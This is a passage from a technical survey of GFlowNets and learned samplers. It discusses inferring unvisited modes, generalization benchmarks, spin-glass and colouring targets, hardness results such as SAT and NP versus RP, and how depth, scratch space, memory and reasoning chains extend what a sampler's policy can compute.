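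On the reward with isolated modes, no method gained from more members. Younis and colleagues explain that the difficulty there is reaching any mode, and that dividing the space does not change this. The grid has 1,023 modes among about 10^12 cells, or about one per billion cells, with no plateau around them to guide the search. If 64 members divided the grid evenly, each would have about 16 modes among 17 billion cells, which is the same proportion.

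One method, an evolutionary one by Ikram and colleagues, did find every mode on this reward with up to eight members. It trains one GFlowNet on the best paths from a population of randomly mutated copies. The mutations produce paths that a gradient-trained policy would be very unlikely to draw, which may be why the method succeeded. Its performance declined quickly with more members because, under the fixed budget, the one trained sampler got fewer updates.

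## Inferring modes the sampler has never visited

In every method described so far, a training path must reach a mode before the sampler can learn to produce it. The main hope for amortization on hard targets is that a network can learn to produce most modes without this step. If the modes follow a pattern, a network trained on some of them may give high probability to others that no training path has reached.

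### Three modes that suggest a fourth

Jain and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a reward function that has three known modes. The modes seem to lie on a grid, so a learner that can generalize may predict a fourth at the remaining grid point. A Markov chain can't make such predictions, so in their view amortized samplers could do much better than MCMC on rewards with this kind of structure.

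A network could predict a peak it has never visited if it scores each cell by multiplying a factor for its row by a factor for its column. For example, a two-dimensional HyperGrid with eight cells per side might have peaks of reward 2.5 wherever each coordinate is 1 or 6. Once the network fits the peaks at (1,1), (1,6) and (6,1), its score for (6,6) must be 2.5 × 2.5 / 2.5 = 2.5. A table with a separate entry for every cell could fit the same three peaks equally well, but its entry for (6,6) would not depend on them.

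The prediction doesn't have to be reliable to be useful during training. If there is no fourth peak, the sampler visits (6,6), receives a low reward, and the loss soon lowers the probability of going there. The opposite error lasts much longer, because a sampler that wrongly gives (6,6) almost no probability rarely receives the reward that would correct it.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the modes follow a pattern, the modes seen so far are enough to identify it, and the network's inductive bias favours it. Inductive bias is the tendency to learn some functions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Suppose training on the three-bit target has covered every string except 111. The seven known rewards fit both the rule "high when all bits are equal", which gives 111 a reward of 10, and the rule "high when there are no 1s", which gives it 0.1. The prediction for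 111 therefore depends on the network's inductive bias.

In *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024) describe the "aspirational strength" of GFlowNets as the ability to find such patterns and extend them to unseen parts of the reward. Their experiments test a demanding version of this ability, in which the new objects need longer construction paths than any in the training data.

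### Tests that withhold part of the space

A direct way to test generalization is to hide some objects during training, then compare the network's probabilities for them with the exact ones. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, built a benchmark for this from all graphs with up to seven nodes, each in one of two colours. The benchmark has 72,296 states, few enough to compute the exact probability of every graph in about ten seconds.

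Atanackovic and Bengio define three rewards of increasing difficulty. The easiest depends only on how many nodes have each colour. A harder one depends on whether nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour. The hardest requires finding groups of four mutually connected nodes in which at least three share a colour. They hide some graphs with at least six nodes from training, along with every graph that the construction steps can make from them. Hiding graphs at random would be an easier test, because most hidden graphs would then have similar graphs in the training data.

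A sampler can fail on hidden graphs because the correct policy is hard to extrapolate or because training never gets near it. To test the first possibility separately, the researchers computed the exact flows and trained networks to copy them on the visible graphs. They acknowledge that this leaks information about the hidden graphs, since the flow through a visible state includes reward from everything reachable from it. For example, if 111 is the hidden string on the three-bit target, the correct flow through the visible state 11 is 10.1, of which 10 comes from 111. In ordinary training, a sampler would estimate that flow as 0.1, because it would have only the visible string 110 to learn from.

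Atanackovic and Bengio also compared how well networks fit the real functions and versions with the rewards shuffled among the graphs. A network can only memorize shuffled rewards, so a gap between the two training curves shows that the real rewards have structure the network can use. They conclude that the functions GFlowNets learn have an underlying structure that helps GFlowNets generalize.

However, some of that structure is unrelated to where the reward is. Even with shuffled rewards, the flow through a small graph depends on how many larger graphs can be made from it, which is determined by the construction rules alone. A network that learns this will predict flows better on average but will be no more likely to find a hidden mode.

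Atanackovic and Bengio also found that GFlowNets were sensitive to off-policy training and to training on a fixed data set, which complicates the remedies in the earlier sections. They call this surprising and somewhat at odds with existing knowledge. The reward implied by the learned flows, however, was robust to changes in the training data. One possible reading is that a network can learn the value of finished objects from many kinds of data, but needs data closer to its own samples to learn the early construction choices, which depend on sums over many objects. If so, paths from an explorer may supply the missing modes and still leave errors in how the sampler divides probability between them.

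Covering most of the space during training also does not guarantee that a GFlowNet learns the target. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task in which the sampler selects a fixed number of items. Each item has a utility between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of a set's reward is the sum of its items' utilities. During training, a mask blocked item 1. If the task is to choose 3 items out of 32, for example, 4,495 of the 4,960 possible sets, or 90.6%, do not contain item 1. In the experiments, the mask left 81% or 91% of the sets reachable. The GFlowNet failed to learn the target in both cases, while one trained with ordinary random steps succeeded.

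No learner could have succeeded with the mask, because the training data contained no information about the utility of item 1. In the 32-item example, the sets with item 1 could hold between 4% and 22% of the target, depending on the utilities. The pattern is simple, and the utility of item 1 is the only number missing. If a single training path included item 1, a network that had learned to add up utilities could predict the rewards of the other 464 sets that contain it.

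The same paper derives a bound that makes this dependence on the training data explicit. Up to a constant factor,

```
total variation distance  ≤  √( (1 + χ²) · average squared balance error in training )
```

Here χ² measures how far the distribution of training objects is from uniform, and it is infinite if some object never appears. It plays a similar role to the coverage ratio of Hu and colleagues. So the bound is useless in the 32-item example with the mask. If one training path in a thousand contained item 1, and the sets were otherwise drawn evenly, 1 + χ² would be about 9.6, and the bound would be only about three times looser than with uniform data.

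da Silva and colleagues also derive statistical guarantees of generalization, which they describe as the first for GFlowNets that are tight enough to be informative. With high probability, the average error on new samples is at most the training error plus a penalty, which shrinks as the number of training paths grows and increases slowly with path length. But the new samples have to come from the same exploratory policy as the training paths. The guarantee therefore covers unseen objects of a kind that more training would have reached anyway, and offers little reassurance about a mode that this policy would take a billion paths to find.

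### The parity rule

The HyperGrid rewards of Younis and colleagues, introduced in the last section, can serve as a graded test of inference because they differ in how common the modes are and in how hard it is to describe their locations. All of these grids have ten coordinates. The figures for the coprime and parity rewards use the paper's example settings.

| Reward | Cells per mode | Where the modes are |
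| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | About 1.07 billion | Every coordinate is 1 or 14, but not all are 1 |
| Original | About 9.8 million | Every coordinate is 1 or 8 |
| Coprime | At least 110 | Every coordinate has one of ten allowed values, and some pairs share no prime factor |
| Parity | 16 | The bits of the ten coordinates satisfy a parity rule |

Under the parity rule, each coordinate is a number from 0 to 15 written as four bits. A cell is a top-level mode if its ten coordinates have an even number of 1s in each of the four bit positions. Any nine coordinates of a top-level mode therefore determine the tenth. For example, with three coordinates, if the first two are 5 (0101) and 3 (0011), the third must be 6 (0110).

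Changing one coordinate by 1 always flips its last bit, so two top-level modes are never neighbours. Knowing any nine of the ten coordinates also gives no information about whether a cell is a mode, because exactly one of the 16 possible values of the tenth makes it one. A network can still learn the rule one bit position at a time. If cells are sampled uniformly, one in 16 is a mode. A policy that satisfied the rule for one bit position would double that rate to one in eight, and each further position would double it again.

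Younis and colleagues designed this reward so that a policy that infers the rule from a few modes could predict all the others. They report only the number of distinct modes found, but this allows a rough estimate of how much the policies learned. Two independent samplers using subtrajectory balance found 91 million modes in at most 262 million paths, so at least 35% of the paths ended in a new mode. Drawing the same number of cells at random would have given about 6%, or 16 million modes.

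Staying close to the starting corner could not explain the difference. Where every coordinate is below 8, all the first bits are 0 and one cell in eight is a mode, which is still far below 35%. Where every coordinate is below 4, one cell in four is a mode, but this part of the grid has only 262,144 modes.

The result with 64 independent samplers is more striking. They found 82 million modes in total, so an average sampler must have found at least 1.3 million in at most 4.1 million paths. That is a tiny share of the 69 billion modes on the grid, but about a third of the sampler's paths ended in new modes, which it could not have achieved by memorizing modes. This is probably the best evidence in the GFlowNet literature discussed here that a policy can infer a rule with no local gradient, provided that the experiments used the example version of the rule and the counts refer to its strictest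 level.

The stop action makes the inference easier because a policy on this grid can raise coordinates until it reaches a cell that satisfies the rule, and then stop. The policy only has to detect when it is in a mode, without planning a route there.

The counts are cumulative, so they don't test the final sampler. A rate of 35% also doesn't show how much of the rule the policy has learned, because even an exact sampler would stop on many ordinary cells, given how many there are. Nor do the counts show how many examples the policy needed, and a million modes is far more than a handful. No part of the grid was excluded from training. A stricter test would exclude a region, such as every cell whose first two coordinates are both above 11, and then check the sampler's probabilities there. Training would still include every value of each coordinate, which avoids the problem of item 1.

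How quickly a given architecture learns the rule may also depend on the training loss, since with trajectory balance the counts of independent samplers fell steeply when each received fewer updates.

The sparse reward has a far simpler pattern than parity. Every coordinate of every mode is 1 or 14, which is almost exactly the pattern Jain and colleagues describe, so a network that multiplies one factor per coordinate could infer all 1,023 modes from a few well-chosen examples. But the modes are so rare and isolated that most samplers find few or no examples to learn from. The parity reward has the opposite problem, because samplers find examples constantly but the rule is difficult to infer. A target with both rare modes and a difficult rule would be harder than either, and statistical physics has many such targets.

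### Spin glasses and random colourings

A spin glass is a model of many interacting variables, called spins, each equal to +1 or −1. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they are equal and others when they are opposite, and which of the two applies to each pair is random. No configuration gives every interacting pair its lower energy. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is its energy and T is the temperature, so a GFlowNet can use this expression as its reward.

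The conflict appears with just three spins if every pair has lower energy when its spins are opposite. Two of the spins must be equal, so no configuration satisfies all three pairs. Six of the eight configurations satisfy two pairs and are tied for best. A large network with many such loops has many low-energy configurations, and moving from one to another can require changing a large share of the spins. The Ising model from the earlier section on exploration has no such conflicts, so it has only two main modes.

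Temperature controls how rugged the target is. At high temperature, random variation dominates and sampling is easy. As the temperature falls in the spin-glass phase, more local minima appear, separated by high barriers, and near zero temperature their number grows exponentially with the number of spins (Pozas-Kerstjens, Muñoz-Gil et al., 2019, *Efficient training of energy-based models via spin-glass control*). A Markov chain that flips one spin at a time gets trapped behind the barriers, while a method that takes larger steps has to deal with an exponential number of minima.

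Random graph colouring presents a similar difficulty. Each node of a randomly connected graph must be given one of a few colours so that no two connected nodes have the same colour. In the version used for sampling, each clash (a connected pair with matching colours) adds to the energy. Many clashes are acceptable at high temperature, but only colourings with the fewest possible clashes remain at zero temperature.

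These targets have some symmetries that a network could use. In a spin glass without external fields, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so every mode has a mirror image. Exchanging the colours in a three-colour solution gives five more solutions. A sampler that has seen one mode can therefore infer a few others, as in the fourth-mode argument. But to find a mode unrelated to the known ones by symmetry, it has to use the random interactions. These determine where all the modes are, but three known modes are not enough to infer an unrelated fourth.

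### Autoregressive networks on the colouring problem

Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems*, tested whether neural networks can speed up sampling on targets of this kind. They argue that earlier positive results came from problems that were too small or too easy. One group used a spin glass with about 20 spins, which has only about a million configurations. Another used up to 225 spins on a two-dimensional grid, where an ordinary algorithm can find the lowest-energy configuration in polynomial time.

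Their samplers are autoregressive networks, which choose the variables one at a time in a fixed order, with probabilities that depend on the values already chosen. The network proposes a complete configuration, and a Markov chain accepts it with probability

```
min( 1,  [ R(new) · q(old) ] / [ R(old) · q(new) ] )
```

where q is the network's probability of producing a configuration. In the long run, this step corrects any error in the network, but the wait can be impractical. With the collapsed three-bit sampler as the network, a chain at 000 receives 111 as a proposal about once in a million steps. A chain at 111 receives 000 almost every time, but accepts it only once in a million.

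Small errors also add up as the number of variables grows. If the average log ratio between target and network is off by 0.1 per variable, 250 variables give a total error of 25, or a typical probability ratio of about 70 billion. The chain would then reject nearly every proposal.

Ciarella and colleagues trained the network in three ways. When an ordinary sampler could supply true samples, they fitted the network to these by maximum likelihood, which tests whether the architecture can represent the target. They also minimized the reverse KL divergence on the network's own samples. Finally, they used sequential tempering, which starts at a high temperature, where samples are easy to get. The trained network then proposes samples at a slightly lower temperature, a Markov chain corrects them, and the network is retrained on the corrected samples.

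On the two-dimensional spin glass, nearly every combination of network and training method worked down to very low temperatures, and Ciarella and colleagues confirmed that learned proposals can give a speed-up. Training on the reverse divergence was more prone to mode collapse. None of the methods worked well on the colouring problem, including a network that followed the structure of the graph, which they tried after the standard networks did poorly. The failures began at moderately high temperatures, before the target enters its glassy phase.

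These samplers were autoregressive models, not GFlowNets, but an autoregressive sampler has the same form as a GFlowNet on a tree, like the one that writes three-bit strings from left to right. Minimizing the reverse divergence also has the same expected gradient as on-policy trajectory balance, up to a constant factor. The failure of reverse-divergence training therefore applies quite directly to a GFlowNet with the same network and fixed order. Sequential tempering resembles off-policy training with sequential Monte Carlo, so its failure suggests that those methods may fail too.

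The comparison is limited because a GFlowNet can choose which node to colour next and train on paths from many sources at once. Ciarella and colleagues' benchmark is also stricter than many uses of a GFlowNet, since it requires a close match in probability over the whole configuration. A negative result for a handful of architectures in 2023 does not rule out better ones, especially networks designed around the interactions of a particular problem.

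### Where learned samplers beat Monte Carlo

Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023) address the question without training a network in *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*. They assume the sampler solves each intermediate problem as well as the best known efficient algorithm could, then ask whether it would succeed.

For an autoregressive sampler, the intermediate problem is to estimate the missing part of an object from the part already chosen. Take a true sample, erase some of its variables, and infer them from the rest. At the start of construction everything is erased, and at the end nothing is. The forward policy of a GFlowNet that has written 40 of 120 bits has to solve the same problem for the next bit. Flow and diffusion samplers face a similar task, except that noise covers the whole object instead of erasing part of it. (The flows in this kind of sampler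 are continuous transformations of random noise and are unrelated to the flows of a GFlowNet.)

The intermediate problem can be hard even when the target is not. At some stage of construction, it may have two competing solutions, one based on the variables already chosen and one that depends little on them. Efficient algorithms can get stuck in the second, uninformative solution when the first is correct. Physicists call the switch between the two a first-order phase transition, and Ghio and colleagues argue that a learned sampler whose path crosses one cannot sample efficiently. A Markov chain that makes small changes to complete objects does not have to solve these intermediate problems.

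Their conclusions depend on the type of problem:

| Problem | Range | Markov chain methods | Flow, diffusion and autoregressive samplers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glassy models | High temperature | Efficient | Efficient |
| | Moderate temperature | Efficient | Inefficient |
| | Low temperature | Inefficient | Inefficient |
| Inference from noisy data | Low noise | Efficient | Efficient |
| | Moderate noise | Inefficient | Efficient |
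| | Higher noise, in the hard phase | Inefficient | Inefficient |

The moderate-temperature range may explain why Ciarella and colleagues saw failures outside the glassy phase. An ordinary Markov chain still works in that range, so using a learned sampler makes things worse. The range's upper limit depends on the method, so a different construction order might avoid the transition in some cases.

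The inference problems start from a hidden signal and noisy data generated from it, and the target is the posterior distribution over signals. One example is a large matrix built from a hidden vector whose entries are mostly zero, plus random noise. At moderate noise, message-passing algorithms, which repeatedly combine local estimates, can find the signal, while earlier work predicts that Markov chains get stuck. A sampler that uses such estimates to make each choice would succeed there. Its advantage comes from how it computes each choice and doesn't require it to have seen other modes first.

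This analysis applies to GFlowNets more directly than the colouring experiments do, because it doesn't depend on a particular network or loss. If a GFlowNet fixes one variable at a time in a set order, its correct policy is the answer to the erasure problem, and better exploration would not make that answer easier to compute. However, the analysis applies to random problems in the limit of large size, and the hardness results assume, as researchers in this field believe, that no efficient algorithm does much better than message passing. The analysis also assumes that training would find an efficient algorithm where one exists, which the GFlowNet experiments have not shown.

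Sampling from a posterior over scientific theories is an inference problem, so the favourable comparison at moderate noise is more relevant to a sampler of hypotheses. In the hard phase, though, the data contain enough information to recover the signal with unlimited computation, but no known efficient algorithm recovers it. A sampler trained on such a problem would have to find the right explanation in some other way.

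## What the policy must compute on a hard target

When the modes found so far don't help locate the others, the sampler has to compute where the others are from the definition of the target, such as the interactions in a spin glass or the clauses of a logical formula. The amount of computation depends on what an exact policy has to output at each step.

### Counting solutions at the first step

In a tree, the exact probability of each step is a ratio of two flows, and each flow is the sum of the rewards of all completions reachable from a state. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech et al., 2021) gives the same ratio for models that write text from left to right.

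Take the logical formula

```
(x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3)
```

and give reward 1 to every assignment that satisfies it and 0 to the rest. If x1 is true, both brackets hold whatever x2 and x3 are, which gives four solutions. If x1 is false, x2 and x3 must both be true, which gives one. A sampler that sets x1 first and draws the five solutions uniformly must therefore make x1 true with probability 4/5. To output that number, it has to count.

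A policy that only has to avoid dead ends can compute less. Suppose it tosses a fair coin whenever both values can still lead to a solution. It always produces a solution, but it makes x1 false half the time, so one of the five solutions gets half the probability instead of a fifth. The error grows with the formula. With twenty brackets, from (x1 or x2) to (x1 or x21), about a million solutions have x1 true and only one has x1 false, but the policy still produces that one in half of its samples.

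Starting from an exact sampler for a simpler target still requires counting. Three fair coin tosses sample all eight assignments uniformly. Restricting such a sampler to a chosen set of objects means multiplying the probability of each step from s to t by h(t)/h(s), where h(s) is the chance that the sampler, starting from s, ends in the set. Here h is 5/8 at the start and 1 once x1 is true, so the corrected first step has probability 0.5 × 1/(5/8), which is again 4/5. da Silva and colleagues use this correction, known as Doob's h-transform, to relate the members of their mixture to a single base sampler. They note that h is hard to compute in general, even when the base policy is known.

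Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove how hard this computation can be. Their model writes m random bits and then checks them against a formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one more symbol before ending. Each step takes little computation, but the probability that the text ends right after the m bits is the number of solutions divided by 2^m, which is 5/8 for the formula above. Sampling from this model conditioned on the text having a certain length therefore requires counting the formula's solutions. This counting problem is #P-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for counting the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

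### One fixed target or a new target for each query

For one fixed target, the network doesn't have to do the counting when it samples, because training can store the answer in the weights. A network that only samples from the formula above needs to store the number 0.8 and a few others. The weights can also hold what is needed for a larger fixed target. If a target over 120-bit strings has a thousand isolated modes of equal reward, a list of them takes about 15 kilobytes, and the exact policy can be computed from the list. The hard part is finding the modes during training, because a random string has a chance of less than one in 10^33 of being one of them.

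A query-conditional sampler is a single network that takes a query as input and must sample from that query's target distribution. For example, the query could be a formula and the target a distribution over its solutions. With 120 variables and 500 clauses of three variables each, there are more than 10^2,000 possible formulas, so no network could store an answer for each. The network has to compute the probabilities for a new formula when it receives one. Similarly, a sampler of hypotheses that must explain new data has to compute its probabilities when the data arrive.

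Lin and colleagues show that if the number of parameters may grow exponentially with the length of the string, a network can store a tree with one node per prefix and look up every probability in linear time. For 120-bit strings, that tree has about 10^36 nodes. They call a model compact if its number of parameters grows only polynomially. A compact model can't store a separate entry for every prefix, so exponentially many strings have to share the same parameters.

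### Why no fast sampler can handle every formula

The satisfiability problem, SAT, asks whether a formula has any solution at all. Like the subset-sum problem in the section on mixtures, it is NP-complete. Suppose a sampler runs in time polynomial in the length of the formula and, for every satisfiable formula, puts at least a tenth of its probability on solutions. Then the following procedure decides satisfiability:

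1. Draw 100 assignments from the sampler.
2. Check each one against the formula, which is quick.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of them is a solution, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

The answer is always right for an unsatisfiable formula. For a satisfiable one, it is wrong only if none of the 100 draws satisfies the formula, which has probability at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. RP is the class of problems with randomized procedures that have this kind of one-sided error. Since SAT is NP-complete, the sampler's existence would imply that all of NP is in RP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

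The argument assumes little about the sampler, which may ignore all but one solution of each formula and get every proportion wrong. A constant share smaller than a tenth would also suffice with more draws, as would a share that shrinks only polynomially with the length of the formula. The argument also applies to GFlowNets with strictly positive rewards. If each solution has reward 1 and each other assignment of the n variables has reward 4^−n, the other assignments have a total reward of at most 2^−n. A sampler within a total variation distance of 0.9 of every such target would therefore put almost a tenth of its probability on solutions.

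Adding an easily produced object with reward 1 to every target turns this into a result about mode collapse. If the formula has no solution, that object has almost all the probability. If it has one solution, the target has two equal modes. A sampler that always produces the easy object is nearly exact in the first case but misses half the probability in the second. A fast sampler that gave solutions a tenth of the probability whenever they exist could be used to decide satisfiability, as before. So unless NP equals RP, every fast query-conditional sampler loses modes on some formulas.

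The argument so far treats the sampler as a fixed program, but training might take longer than polynomial time and produce weights that no fast procedure could have found. To cover this case, we can allow a separate network for each formula length n, with size polynomial in n and weights from any source. If a network gives solutions a tenth of the probability, the chance that all of 7n draws miss is below 2^−n. There are at most 2^n formulas written in n bits, so for some fixed choice of random numbers, the draws include a solution to every satisfiable one. Storing those numbers with the weights gives a polynomial-size circuit that decides satisfiability for every formula of that length. NP would then lie inside P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, and most researchers consider this very unlikely too.

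Lin and colleagues constructed a target whose rewards are quick to compute but whose exact next-symbol probabilities no compact model can compute in polynomial time, even with unlimited data and training, unless NP lies inside P/poly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if P differs from NP, there is a fast left-to-right model and a quickly checked constraint such that no other fast left-to-right model can produce exactly the texts that meet the constraint. This result needs only the weaker assumption because it doesn't allow for weights of unknown origin.

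### Hard cases and typical queries

These theorems guarantee only that every fast sampler fails on some formulas. Those formulas could be rare and unlike the queries that users send. The theorems concern growth with formula length, so they rule out nothing for formulas of any fixed length.

Some problems, however, seem to be hard on nearly every instance. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers texts that give a number m and then its two prime factors. Such texts are easy to generate by choosing two random primes and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to write m first and then factor it. The paper assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than 1% of such products once the primes are long enough. Under that assumption, the output distribution of any ordinary left-to-right model is at a statistical distance of at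 least 0.99 from the correct one, out of a maximum of 1.

The difficulty comes from the order of construction. If the target is the whole collection of such texts, a designer can let a GFlowNet write the primes first. A query-conditional sampler cannot do this because the user supplies m. Hidden variables also help only when the model generates the whole text. Lin and colleagues show that a left-to-right model with hidden variables can produce exactly the strings of any language in NP. It could, for instance, choose a hidden assignment and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. This generates satisfiable formulas, but it does not solve a formula that the user supplies.

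The colouring and spin-glass results in the last section also concern typical instances, but of random problems. Scientific questions differ from problems on random graphs and from factoring products of primes, and we don't know how often they are this hard. They usually have structure that a researcher or a network can exploit, which is one reason science makes progress without solving NP-complete problems in general.

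### Where the missing computation can go

If the correct probabilities for a query take more work than one pass through the network allows, that work can go in several places.

| Place | When the work happens | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | During training | They cannot store an answer for every possible query |
| The depth of the network | At each construction step | The number of layers is usually fixed |
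| The number of construction steps | While the object grows | Only the partial object passes from one step to the next |
| Extra states used as scratch space | Before or between construction steps | Training has to account for what the sampler writes there |
| A loop outside the network | Around the network at sampling time | Drawing a sample is no longer a short, fixed procedure |

The weights can store a method as well as answers, but running the method still takes depth, steps or an outer loop. The simplest outer loop draws samples and discards those that fail a check. This takes a hundred draws per accepted sample on average if 1% of samples pass, and becomes impractical if only one in 10^20 does. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a more selective version, in which a base model generates several possible continuations and a second network uses them to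 predict the next word. An observer can see the candidates that such a loop generates.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Research has established fairly precisely how depth and scratch space extend what transformers, the architecture of current language models, can compute. A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of sequential operations in each pass, however long its input. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place such networks inside the class TC0 when they must answer immediately, without scratch space. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates.

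TC0 includes multiplying two numbers and checking whether a given assignment satisfies a formula. It probably excludes tasks that require a long chain of dependent operations, such as working out where five cards end up after a thousand shuffles. That task is complete for NC1, the class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

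Intermediate steps raise this limit. When a transformer writes a chain of thought, each symbol it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so it can write down the output of one logic gate and read it back to compute the next. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that T such steps are enough to simulate any circuit of size T. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms (the class P). For the shuffled cards, a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

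The extra steps can be hidden. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it outputs anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can reproduce any deterministic computation that a chain of thought performs, with the same number of iterations. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs a family of networks that simulate a given Turing machine and in which hidden iterations can replace written steps. The construction does not show that this is possible in arbitrary models.

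Parity equations, which generalize the parity rule in the last section, are an example of a target that needs this extra depth. Each equation requires a group of bits to contain an even (or odd) number of 1s. Suppose a query consists of 100 independent equations on 120 bits, and the target is uniform over the solutions. There are 2^20 solutions, about a million, scattered among about 10^36 strings. The exact policy is still simple, because at every step the bits already written either determine the next bit or leave it completely free, so its probability of being 1 is 0, 1 or 1/2. Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove variables, determines which of these applies in about a million bit operations. No known constant-depth circuit can do this for systems of every size, but a polynomial number of intermediate steps is enough.

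A polynomial amount of scratch space extends what the sampler can compute from TC0 to P. This is still not enough for general formulas, because satisfiability lies outside P unless P equals NP. These theorems all concern what some choice of weights could compute, not whether training would find such weights.

### The policy remembers only the partial object

In a standard GFlowNet, the 120 steps that construct a 120-bit string don't by themselves supply the missing sequential computation, because the policy chooses each step from the current state alone, regardless of how construction reached that state. Madan and colleagues include this Markov property in the definition, and add that any distribution over paths that has the property comes from some forward policy.

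On the parity target, a network with enough depth could run the elimination at the first step and determine whether the first bit is free. It then writes one bit and keeps none of its other results, so it has to run the elimination again at the next step. Repeating the elimination 120 times multiplies the work by 120, which would be feasible. But a network too shallow to finish the elimination in one pass cannot spread the work across steps, because it can store intermediate results only in the string itself.

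The string has no spare space where the policy can store intermediate results. In a tree, the target determines the exact probability of every step, so a policy that changed a bit to record an intermediate result would sample the wrong distribution. When many paths lead to the same object, the policy has some freedom in the order of construction, but any intermediate results it records would have to consist of pieces of the finished object.

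Transformers usually save some of their internal results for earlier symbols and reuse them. This reduces computation, but only layers above the one that produced a saved result can use it, so the longest chain of dependent operations is still no longer than the number of layers.

### Path memory, cycles and reasoning chains

da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, give the policy an explicit memory. A vector or matrix W accompanies the partial object, and the network updates it at every step:

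```
W_t = W_{t−1} + φ(s_t, W_{t−1})
```

The function φ is learned together with the policy, which takes both the state and W as input. The balance losses remain valid if we treat each pair of state and memory as a single state.

In a tree, only one path leads to each state, so the memory contains no information that the partial object lacks. It does provide more sequential computation, since the choice at step 40 can build on 39 earlier updates. This may help a network compute the flow ratios, but it doesn't change their correct values. The paper proves that if the backward policy ignores the memory, the exact forward policy depends only on the original state, even in graphs with many paths.

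On synthetic sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of six, the memory reduced the error from 0.243 to 0.055, measured by comparing probabilities within small sets of objects. On two DNA design tasks the error fell less, from 0.165 to 0.135 and from 0.175 to 0.130. The synthetic sequences suit a memory unusually well because their reward is a sum of one term per position. The flow through a prefix therefore depends only on its length and the total of its terms so far, and a small memory can store that running total. The synthetic result is little evidence of how well a memory would work on targets whose flows have no such summary.

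Memory accumulated along the path also can't help with the first choices. In the counting example, the sampler has to output a probability of 4/5 before it has taken any steps, and errors near the root can distort the sampled distribution the most. Extra computation would have to happen before construction begins.

Allowing cycles in the graph is another way to get more steps. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) allows the sampler to return to a state it has already visited. The flow through a state then represents the expected number of visits instead of the probability of a visit. If a path visits state b twice on average, b has twice the flow of the initial state. The policy still takes only the current state as input, but that state can now serve as scratch space, because the sampler can write bits, use them and later overwrite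 them.

A GFlowNet on a graph with cycles could start with a complete assignment, flip variables one at a time and stop when the formula is satisfied. An observer could record this search, because each candidate would be a state on the path. However, the paths have no upper limit on their length, and standard losses can lead to very long ones. Morozov and colleagues therefore add a penalty on total flow, which favours short paths. The penalty keeps sampling fast, but it also discourages extra steps that the sampler could use for computation.

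Reasoning chains relax the memory limit most directly. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) fine-tunes a language model with a GFlowNet loss to write a text Z that connects a given X to a given Y. If X is "The cat was hungry" and Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", a good Z is "She ate a mouse". When X is a question and Y is its answer, Z is a chain of reasoning. The policy conditions on the query and everything it has written so far, so it can write an intermediate result in one sentence and use it in the next. When trained on 50 demonstrations of integer arithmetic with an external tool, the method did 63% better than both supervised fine-tuning and PPO.

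A chain can make the answer easier to compute and still be hard to sample. Its reward is the probability that the original language model gives to the chain and the answer together, so the sampler can't write whatever chain would be convenient. The exact probability of the chain's first word is again a ratio of sums over all possible chains. Hu and colleagues train a sampler to approximate these conditional probabilities because they are hard to compute.

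A GFlowNet could instead write notes that are not part of the finished object. Each path then passes through some notes before it builds x, and trajectory balance becomes

```
Z · P_F(notes) · P_F(x | notes)  =  R(x) · P_B(notes | x)
```

where P_F(x | notes) is the probability of the remaining steps and, for simplicity, each choice of notes leaves only one way to build x. If a fixed calculation produces the notes from the query, both probabilities of the notes are 1 and the equation reduces to the ordinary one. For the counting example, the notes could be the numbers 4 and 5, and the first construction step would only have to divide them. If the notes include random guesses, the backward policy has to learn how likely each set of notes is for a given object. Sampling stays easy, but the probability of producing x becomes a sum over all possible notes. This is the price that Lin and colleagues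 attach to models with hidden variables.

### Computation that depends on the query without search

Internal search is computation inside the network, during sampling, that generates, compares and discards candidates for the given instance. The hardness results limit how fast any algorithm can be, whether or not it uses internal search.

Several methods compute exact flows without generating and testing candidate strings. Gaussian elimination does this for the parity equations. Dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller versions of the same problem, works whenever a small summary of the earlier choices is enough. Pachet and Roy give the same condition for exact conditioning to be tractable. For example, in a formula on 120 variables that forbids any two neighbouring variables from both being false, the number of ways to complete a partial assignment depends only on the value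 of its last variable and the number of variables remaining. If a_k is the number of completions when k variables remain and the last one was true, then a_k = a_{k−1} + a_{k−2}. About 120 additions therefore count all 10^25 solutions, and the first variable should be true with probability 0.618.

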